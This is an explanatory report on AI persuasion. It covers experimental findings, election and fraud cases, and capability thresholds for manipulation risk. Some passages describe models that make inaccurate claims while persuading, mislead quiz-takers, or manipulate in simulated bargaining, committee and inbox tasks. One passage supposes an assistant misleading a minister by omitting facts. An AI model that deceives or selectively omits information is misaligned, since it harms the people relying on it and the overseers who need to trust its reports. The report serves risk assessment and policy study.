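In the 2025 study, a model with web access checked 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

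- The updated GPT-4o made about 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the older version.
- When researchers told the updated GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

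The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate but no more persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't universal. In the 2026 study, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

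In that study, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Nobody intended this pattern, and a company that tested only for deliberate deception would miss it.

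### From opinions to actions

Changing a rating takes no effort, so results on behaviour are important. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which UK adults were asked to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

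These effects are large, but they weren't larger in the conditions that changed opinions more. The instruction to use facts did best at changing attitudes and worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a modest link, but probably not a strong one.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A model can therefore be politically useful by getting sympathisers to act, even if it changes no one's opinion.

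In the experiment with canvassers, the AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

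These effects on behaviour are clearer than those in Google DeepMind's nine experiments, but the tasks and comparisons differ. The British teams compared their models with a neutral chat or no persuasion at all, which makes a chatbot look much stronger than comparing it with persuasive cards, as Google DeepMind did.

### What the experiments leave out

All the participants were paid volunteers. In the 2025 study they could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that they were interested. But they had already signed up for a study. Outside one, many people would stop reading at the first paragraph about housing policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary attention perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion in practice.

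The conversations were also one-sided, since each model was told to argue for a single position and no opponent replied. In a campaign, the other party would have its own canvassers, adverts and perhaps chatbots, and some of the effects might cancel out. Most participants also had no reason to distrust the model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting mistaken beliefs about economics when people thought it was biased. In Lin's experiments, however, people knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

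Participants may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues respond that such politeness would hardly last ten months, and the petitions, donations and lost quiz earnings also suggest more than politeness. This seems to be good evidence that the effects are real, but weaker evidence of their exact size, since the part of the effect that faded could include some politeness.

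They also acknowledge that the human persuaders were strangers working by text, and that an experienced politician, a trusted friend or a salesman talking in person might do better.

The biggest limitation of these experiments as evidence of manipulation is that most of the models persuaded by fair means, at least in form. They gave reasons and evidence, and the strategies that changed opinions most relied most on argument. Google DeepMind's policy experiments are consistent with this, because telling the model to use manipulative tactics didn't make it significantly more effective. If this kind of persuasion is dangerous, a rule against trickery would mostly not cover it.

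The line between ordinary persuasion and manipulation is blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, and a conversation in which 30% of the claims are wrong comes close to that. The distinction also depends on why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little real support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about, and both would be ordinary persuasion. But people might instead take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, and a system that exploited this would be bypassing their reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

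The quiz experiment is the clearest test of unfair influence because it had persuaders argue for answers they knew were wrong. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger in misleading people than in helping them. This may be partly because people taking the quiz alone were already right 70% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

### Persuasive power and the size of a model

The models tested in the 2025 study can be compared against the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations and the American states' threshold of 10^26. The training compute figures are estimates, mostly by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the result for Llama comes from a separate experiment with the same design.

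| Model | Estimated training operations | Shift in opinion | Above the EU line | Above the state line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with reward model | 7.5 × 10^23 | About 9 points | No | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.6 points | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.8 points | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 points | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.1 points | Yes | Yes |

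The largest model in this study was less persuasive than two smaller ones. The most persuasive model falls below the American threshold, so the American laws would not have covered it even if they had listed manipulation. The EU's lower threshold would have covered it, but not the small model with the reward model, which was about as persuasive as Grok 3.

Computing power still has some effect on persuasiveness, and the strongest results against human experts came from the largest companies' newest models, which are also the ones most people use. A risk list focused on frontier models therefore covers much of AI's persuasive ability, but developers can't judge how persuasive a model is by its size. The AI's main advantage over the debaters was writing quickly, and small models can do that too.

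The two versions of GPT-4o show a problem with the timing of assessments. After OpenAI updated the model, which was already on the market, it was more than a third more persuasive and noticeably less accurate, though no larger. Google DeepMind, for example, fully reassesses a later version only if its abilities have grown enough. A developer with that policy wouldn't know whether a model's persuasiveness had grown unless it repeated the test on people after each substantial round of post-training.

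## Whether persuasion in experiments becomes large-scale harm

Paid volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to a conversation, but a campaign has to reach its audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it, and most AI studies measure only acceptance.

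### From one conversation to an electorate

Five factors determine how far an effect on volunteers would change a whole population:

- exposure, the share of the population that the message reaches
- attention, the share of those people who stay for the conversation
- effect per contact, the change in the people who do stay
- persistence, how much of that change remains when people act on it
- counter-persuasion, how much of the remainder other voices undo

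The factors multiply, so one very small factor makes the whole result small.

Suppose ten million people vote in a national election, and one campaign uses chatbots to argue for its candidate. All the numbers here are invented. One in five of the people the campaign reaches has a full conversation. Of every 100 who do, five switch from the rival to the candidate. Three of the five return to the rival before election day, and the rival's campaign wins back one more. So 100 conversations produce one lasting switch, which changes the lead by two votes because the rival loses one and the candidate gains one.

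| Share of voters reached | Full conversations | Lasting switches | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 400 votes (0.004 points) |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 votes (0.04 points) |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 votes (0.2 points) |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 votes (0.4 points) |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row, but the result varies a hundredfold. At 1%, the campaign would change the winner only in an extremely close race, while at 50% it could overturn a lead of 15,000 votes.

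A campaign's effect depends just as much on how many people engage with it. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them (0.9%, rather than one in five) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, the invented campaign would change the lead by fewer than 1,800 votes even if it reached all ten million voters.

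A campaign has to attract people to its chatbot, but a company with a popular assistant, or someone who can influence that assistant's answers, already has an audience. If half the voters discussed the election with an assistant that favoured one candidate, and the other factors stayed the same, the lead would change by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. The size of the danger therefore depends a great deal on who is doing the persuading.

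### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material in two experiments with more than 10,000 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. In the second experiment, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

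The researchers then estimated what each method would cost a campaign.

| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect they assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through adverts on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

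Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than adverts depends on assumptions that strongly favour chatbots. Twelve experts estimated how much of the adverts' experimental effect would remain in real life. Their median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530.

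Chen and colleagues used the campaign professionals' price of $50 per thousand advert views, although Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. They deliberately chose figures unfavourable to the adverts, and they acknowledge that they may overstate what chatbots can do.

The chatbot was no more effective than the video per person reached. The paid Meta advert for the chatbot would have produced about 0.044 points of lasting change, averaged over everyone who saw it, compared with 0.05 points for the video. By this calculation, a conversation had a hundred times the effect of a video view, but fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advert started a conversation.

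Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with nearly the same estimates, $48 to $75 per vote for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The paper tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have been more persuasive than professional canvassers in text conversations, so each conversation probably has a larger effect now. If the effect doubled, the cost per vote would halve, but the number of people who want to talk to the chatbot would not grow.

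Two other possibilities could change the calculation more. Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, and they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them. They also suggest that other uses of AI, such as flooding social media, might be cheaper than conversations.

### Elections and influence operations

Observers have documented many political uses of AI since 2024, but documented effects are much harder to find. The cases in the table come from Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic*, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, and Ahmed's (2026) *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

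| Case | What people did | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2024 | Robocalls imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting | Up to 20,000 voters |
| American midterms, November 2026 | Campaigns and their supporters ran close to 300 AI-generated adverts, at a cost of over $187 million | No figure for viewers |
| Iran-linked operation, from July 2025 | Operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and placed about 100 articles in real news outlets | No figure for readers |
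| Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, October 2026 | More than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X targeted the US, Israel and France | Over 1,000 bots boosted the posts; no figure for human readers |
| China-linked accounts on X, 2026 | Three groups of accounts were active before the midterms | Mostly each other |

None of these reports includes a measured change in beliefs or votes. Tech Policy Press cites the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, which found no significant evidence that AI altered the results of the 2024 elections.

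AI-generated adverts may have done little to sway voters in the 2026 midterms. More than 90% of the spending on them supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Michigan, Mike Rogers released an advert showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such adverts were often too absurd to persuade anyone.

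But election results are poor evidence of whether adverts work. The Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted, and Republicans might have done slightly worse or slightly better without the adverts. In Texas, an AI advert that showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat helped promote his rival Ken Paxton, who won the primary. Paxton then lost the general election despite more deepfake adverts, so the two results suggest opposite conclusions.

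These adverts were also short videos that many viewers recognised as fake, whereas the large effects in the laboratory came from conversations. The midterms are therefore better evidence about cheaply made video than about chatbots.

Voters used chatbots during the campaign. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five respondents planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had seen election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Nobody seems to have measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote, but campaign groups already track language models' answers about candidates and advise on how to change them.

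The influence operations had trouble reaching people. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that the China-linked groups drew attention mainly from within their own circles. The Iranian operatives' approach of publishing through a real news outlet was better, because such an outlet already has readers. But publication doesn't show that many people read the articles, most of which were about relations between the US and Iran, not the midterms.

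Companies and researchers can only report what they find. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with an open model on their own computers. Outsiders depend on social media companies for data. In the CNA article, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says some operations come to light much later. Private messages are even harder to track. The evidence makes a large, obvious effect unlikely, but because of these gaps it can't rule out a modest one.

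### Fraud needs much less reach

A fraudster needs his victim to believe him only until the money moves, and usually nobody else is arguing with her in the meantime. He can also profit from a success rate that would be useless in an election. If one call in 10,000 worked and each success brought in $5,000, a million automated calls would earn $500,000. (These numbers are also invented.)

Deepfakes have had a clear effect in individual cases. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

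The total harm from AI persuasion is unknown. The FBI's figure for reported internet-crime losses in 2024, $16.6 billion, doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says underreporting and unreliable statistics make it hard to judge how much harm AI-generated content does.

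Even a complete count of frauds that used AI would overstate AI's contribution, since criminals tricked finance staff with forged emails long before deepfakes. The relevant figure for a risk list is the number of losses that would not have happened without the model. Estimating it would require comparing similar criminals with and without AI, which is difficult.

### The case that reach is the limit

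Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Their main point is that AI increases the supply of misleading content, when the internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads. Those who do read it mostly go looking for it, such as people with unfavourable views of vaccines who visit vaccine-sceptical websites. Most other people get their news from a few sources they trust, and those sources would damage their reputations by passing on fakes.

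Simon and Altay support this with field experiments on real campaigns. A review of 40 such experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in views of the candidates.

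These results are strong because they come from people living their ordinary lives. If professionals who spend billions of dollars can hardly move voters, impressive results from a few minutes in a laboratory are weak evidence that a chatbot could.

Simon still held this view in September 2026. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models have become very good at persuasion but expects them to have more difficulty influencing people in the real world. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media could weaken people's trust in all of them, even if AI hardly affects an election.

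The argument about demand is strongest for unwanted content. A voter can ignore an advert, a stranger's post or a fake news site, but she asks an AI assistant a question because she wants the answer, so her own demand exposes her to any slant in it. The field experiments offer little guidance on this case because they tested adverts and campaign contact, not sources that people choose to consult.

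Simon and Altay had good reason to discount assistants when they wrote. They cited a survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for political news and 27% trusted it for that. The 2026 survey used a different question and sample, so the two don't show an exact trend, but one in five is no longer a small group. Simon and Altay also expect trust in language models to grow as the models become more accurate, and they concede that AI content might matter more where little other information circulates. That would be more true of a race for a local judgeship than a race for president.

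### The case that agents remove the limit

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with one another, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Twenty-two researchers wrote the paper, which later appeared in *Science*. The abilities they describe could strengthen each factor in the chain:

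- For exposure, the agents could map social networks, find receptive communities and join them.
- For attention, a persona that has chatted about fishing for months may get a reply where an advert would not.
- For the effect per contact, the agents could test huge numbers of small variations and keep the ones that work. Many apparently independent voices could also convince people that most of their neighbours agree.
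- For persistence, the agents could stay in a community for years.
- For counter-persuasion, they could harass critics with tailored abuse until the critics withdraw from public life.

Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of that failure to the cost and slowness of human labour. Another possible explanation, based on Simon and Altay's argument, is that the 1% were the people who wanted such content. More agents would solve a labour shortage, but if interest was the limit, they would mostly send more posts to the same 1%.

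This disagreement matters for interpreting the Meta advert, which drew 0.9% of viewers into a conversation. If each approach had an independent 0.9% chance of success, 50 approaches would draw in about 36% of people. If most people simply don't want to discuss politics with a stranger, 50 approaches would achieve little more than one. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A friendly persona would presumably do better than an advert, but no experiment has yet settled how much better.

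Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity. There is little sign of such swarms in use so far. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, finds that the components are emerging but that there is no proof that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. It distinguishes these swarms from fake personas that humans still direct. The Doppelgänger accounts and their supporting bots look more like this older, human-directed method.

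Schroeder and colleagues also describe a tactic that doesn't depend on people reading the propaganda. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, probably so that software collecting text to train AI models will pick them up. If this works, AI assistants will repeat the network's claims to people who trust them. This seems a more convincing way to reach many people than thousands of fake neighbours, because the assistants already have users. But Schroeder and colleagues don't measure how far the tactic has changed any assistant's answers, so this is another documented use whose effect has not been shown so far.

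The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is closer to the sceptics on present harm. It concludes that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but that there is limited systematic evidence that this is widespread or works better than human-made content. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classed as AI-generated, though this figure misses AI-generated content that went unrecognised.

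The experts explain the gap between experiments and real life partly by the cost of distributing content, which is often higher than the cost of writing it. Outside experiments, people also have more to lose from a wrong belief, and they hear competing views. The experts are undecided about whether the risk will rise sharply, as developers train models on user feedback and people grow more dependent on those models, or level off because practical obstacles limit it. ChatGPT's growth from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in about a year is a reason to take the possibility of a sharp rise seriously.

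### When one person is enough

The limits on mass persuasion matter much less when the target is a single minister, general or central banker. The persuader has to reach only one person, and the effect has to last only until that person signs. Persuading an occasional voter has little effect on an election, but persuading one official can determine a decision. If each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of working, a campaign targeting 200 officials would succeed once on average, and the harm would depend on what that official controlled.

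The best experimental evidence comes from a small study summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 30-minute sessions, 108 people worked through realistic scenarios with documents of about 40,000 words and a $30 incentive, while an AI system tried to cause errors. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. The task resembles that of an official who relies on an assistant to get through a long briefing before a meeting. But the study had no human saboteur for comparison, and the participants lacked a minister's experience and staff.

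In a milder example from real correspondence, the same report cites an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. Complaints departments have to read what they receive, so getting their attention isn't a problem. The same is true of many officials, who must answer letters, consider applications and consult the public.

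There are good reasons to doubt that AI adds much here. Its main advantages in the experiments were speed and low cost, which matter less when a government can assign a team of experienced officers to one target. A person who meets the minister regularly can also build trust that a text conversation may never match. Important decisions usually pass through advisers, lawyers and other departments, any of whom may notice that something is wrong.

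These objections apply mainly to an outsider who uses AI to write to the minister. They are weaker if the influence comes through the AI assistant in her own office, because the assistant reads all her papers, answers at any hour and chooses which facts go into the summary, and no human agent does all of that. The assistant could mislead her because its developer or an intruder had tampered with it, or because it was pursuing its own goal. It could do this without changing her values, by leaving out a paragraph that would have changed her mind.

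No well-documented public case shows that an AI system has changed a major government decision in this way. This absence is weaker evidence than the absence of a swayed election, because elections have polls and published results, while a minister's reasoning is mostly private. Chong notes that the targets of such operations have an incentive to keep quiet. The minister might also never find out. Her advisers are her main protection, but they protect her much less if they used the same assistant to prepare their notes.

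## Why a capability threshold struggles to show that a model is safe

The EU code requires its signatories to set a measurable level of manipulative ability, and Google DeepMind has set a provisional one. The developer then argues that a model is safe by comparing its abilities with that preset level. Whether this argument works depends on how the harm happens, and manipulation differs in several ways from the weapons and cyberattacks on the same risk lists.

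### The argument in four premises

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version, an inability argument, in which the developer claims that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The full argument also covers models that could. It has four premises:

- Causing severe harm takes an ability that bad actors lack without the model.
- Developers can measure that ability before release.
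- Below some level of the ability, the model adds a negligible amount of harm.
- Above that level, safeguards can block harmful uses and leave legitimate ones alone.

If all of them hold, a model is acceptable as long as it is below the level or has the safeguards. Google DeepMind nearly states this argument when it defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm.

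The argument for a capability threshold works fairly well for biological weapons. Few people can make a dangerous pathogen, so a model that taught novices to do it would give them an ability they lack. Developers can measure part of this with an uplift study. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the work as a chain in which every stage has to succeed. If a novice has an even chance at four stages and no chance at the fifth, a model that raises the four even chances to 90% adds no harm as long as the fifth stays at zero. There can therefore be a capability level below which a model is harmless. Finally, few people have a legitimate reason to ask for the most dangerous details, so a model can refuse to provide them with little effect on its other users.

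### An ability that bad actors already have

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring what a model adds by dividing how well people do a harmful task with the model's help by how well they do it with ordinary tools. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. A novice who could make a pathogen only with the model's help would raise the flag.

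A developer can't argue that a model is safe because it is unable to persuade people, since even untrained people persuade each other. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models were about 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary participants and 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect.

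Much of a model's persuasive power also comes from cheap training and prompting, so withholding a new model would do little to hinder a propagandist. They could tell an older or smaller model to use many facts in its arguments and get most of the persuasive effect.

The best reply is that bad actors lack scale, because no small group could hire enough canvassers to hold a million conversations. Cyber thresholds already count this kind of ability. Criminals broke into computer networks long before AI, yet OpenAI's cyber threshold covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model able to carry out a whole intrusion would add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year, nearly three-quarters of it from common crimes such as phishing, business email fraud and off-the-shelf malware. If an increase in such crime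 can justify a cyber threshold, a larger volume of ordinary persuasion could justify one for manipulation.

This reply saves the premise but makes the threshold less useful. Any competent chatbot can hold a million conversations, so scale doesn't distinguish a new model from existing ones. Nearly every current chatbot adds scale compared with a world without generative AI, but none does compared with rival chatbots.

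OpenAI's old critical level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. No human persuader can do that, so such a model would give bad actors something new. A developer could reasonably set a threshold there, but a model far below it could still swing a close election.

### Results that do not carry over

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer identifies how harm could happen, derives harmless test tasks from those scenarios, decides how to run the tests, and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. For manipulation, the weakest part of this argument is the connection between the test tasks and the harm.

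Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers, so the volunteers in Google DeepMind's experiments risked no more than a small bonus. Someone who stakes £1 on a chatbot's advice might be much more careful with a pension. But a fraudster can spend weeks working on a victim, while the experimenters had about an hour at most. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

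Tests for weapons have the same limitation, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to deal with it. Researchers would first check whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar harmless tasks. They would use a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one only if the predictions were good enough, for instance if they explained more than a quarter of the variation in new data.

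So far, results from manipulation tests have generalised poorly from one setting to another. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that results in any one of their three subjects (public policy, finance and health) were not highly predictive of results in the others, and their results also differed between countries.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for consistency across tasks instead of subjects. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated settings. In each setting they varied the reward for success, how much the model stood to gain by manipulating, and the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

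| Setting | What the model does | What the researchers measured | What affected the result most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Splits 100 tokens with a copy of itself after each states how much it values them | Overstating the value by more than 10% | The penalty for lying |
| Debate | Argues for a false claim against a truthful opponent | Moving the jurors' average belief by at least 10 points | What the jurors believed beforehand |
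| Village | Decides how much to pay into a common pool | The share of tokens it kept back | The instructions |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's five factual questions about a product | Misleading or false answers | The quality of the product |
| Committee | Rates four candidates while secretly tied to one of them | Bias towards that candidate | The quality of the candidates |
| Inbox | Sorts a user's email under a hidden instruction to bury one topic | How much more often it buried messages on that topic | The instructions |

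Zaman and colleagues then ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, and compared the rankings from the first five settings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models were in the same order in two settings, 0 means that the orders were unrelated, and −1 means that one order was the reverse of the other. The average correlation across the ten pairs of settings was 0.055, and four pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

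If this holds generally, a developer whose model is less manipulative than a rival's in one test can't assume it will be in others. But the evidence is weaker than the number of scenarios suggests. With only six models, two unrelated rankings will often show a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 by chance, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The settings also measured different things. Keeping tokens back from a common pool is selfish but not obviously manipulative, and the debate measured success while the sales task counted misleading answers. The models interacted only with other AI models or scripts, not with people. Zaman and colleagues also don't know whether the models would have behaved differently if they had been less likely to suspect a test.

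The study did find one pattern that carried over to another task. The difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most when a model had to distort facts, as in the sales task, while instructions and real penalties mattered most when it misrepresented or abused its own role, as in bargaining. Zaman and colleagues used this pattern to correctly predict the result of the inbox task before they ran it. The difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant once they allowed for the small number of tasks, but developers could still use the pattern to decide what to vary in their tests.

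A developer could also respond by testing more widely. Google DeepMind needed 10,101 people to test one model on nine combinations of subject and country. At the same rate, ten subjects in ten countries would need more than 110,000 people for each model. For uplift studies in general, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's results from its scores on standard tests and running human trials only as spot checks. For manipulation, that would need an automated score that tracks success with people. The obvious candidate is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but this didn't consistently track success in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

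Defenders of thresholds can fairly point out that biological tests have large gaps too. Anterola and colleagues note that most examine knowledge, and that there are no agreed AI tests for the later stages, which have the highest potential consequences. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes even the lower of its two biological thresholds. The evidence on persuasion is in some ways much better, because tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments and researchers can directly measure how far their views move.

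For manipulation, developers can measure how much a conversation changes people's views on a given subject in a given country, but not how much severe harm would follow. Cyber tests come closer to measuring harm because testers can let a model attack a simulated company network from start to finish, and that network behaves much like a real one. Simulated people are a poorer substitute for real ones. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that AI models are easier to manipulate than humans in equivalent settings.

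### Harm without an obvious step

Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm done by each success. For a pathogen, a single success could be catastrophic and most people's chance of success is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether a model raises that chance. For mass persuasion, each success does very little harm and the chance of success is never zero, but there can be millions of attempts.

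Suppose one model changes the minds of 5 in 100 people who discuss politics with it, and another changes the minds of 10 in 100. The weaker model runs inside a popular assistant and has two million such conversations, so it changes 100,000 minds. The stronger one has half a million and changes 50,000. Under a threshold of 8 in 100, developers would restrict the stronger model and release the weaker one, even though the weaker one changes twice as many minds.

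This is the same effect of reach as in the earlier electorate example, and a test before release can't capture it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. They meant their experiments partly as an indicator of this, but an indicator can't show where harm stops being negligible.

A developer could try to include reach in the threshold. Anterola and colleagues adjust their estimate of cyber harm for how the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and publishing the model's weights can count as more. For manipulation, a developer could set a stricter level for a popular assistant than for a specialist tool. The EU code's Measure 4.1 would allow this if the tier still included a measure of ability. But the developer would have to guess before release how many people will discuss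 politics or money with the model, and how many of them will be dealing with an operator who wants to mislead them.

Few people have proposed actual numbers, and those who have ran into different problems.

| Risk | Proposed level | Which models reach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (Anterola and colleagues) | Completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least once, within a fixed computing budget | GPT-5.5 (2 of 10 attempts) and Claude Mythos Preview (6 of 10), but not Claude Opus 4.6 (none) | The estimates of harm rest largely on assumed figures |
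| Biological weapons (Anterola and colleagues) | None | Not applicable | Too little evidence to defend a number |
| Manipulation (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Persuades successfully in more than 60% of attempts | Nearly all models tested on other models | The level doesn't come from an estimate of harm |

The Shanghai laboratory sets its "yellow line" at 60%. In the 2025 report, nearly all models crossed it when trying to persuade other models, and Claude Sonnet 4 also crossed it when trying to persuade people. In the next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), six newer models succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts. Since nearly every model is above the line, it does little to distinguish the dangerous ones. The laboratory couldn't assess the "red line" for severe mass manipulation because its tests lasted only one session.

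The numbers for cyber risk are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their adjustments for different kinds of release as their own assumptions. The companies don't agree on a cyber threshold either. Anthropic dropped its unfinished cyber category in February 2026, so Mythos Preview triggered no formal cyber threshold, even though it did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network.

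This reply is right about the harm estimates, but the cyber proposal doesn't depend on them. An attack that fails halfway usually achieves little, so there is a real difference between a model that never completes one and a model that sometimes does. Anterola and colleagues say their trigger would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Persuasion has no such dividing line between a model that moves people by six points and one that moves them by seven.

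### Human baselines

A better reply is to base the missing level on human performance. A developer could say that a model reaches the threshold when it persuades better than a professional canvasser, a standard that is easy to understand and possible to test.

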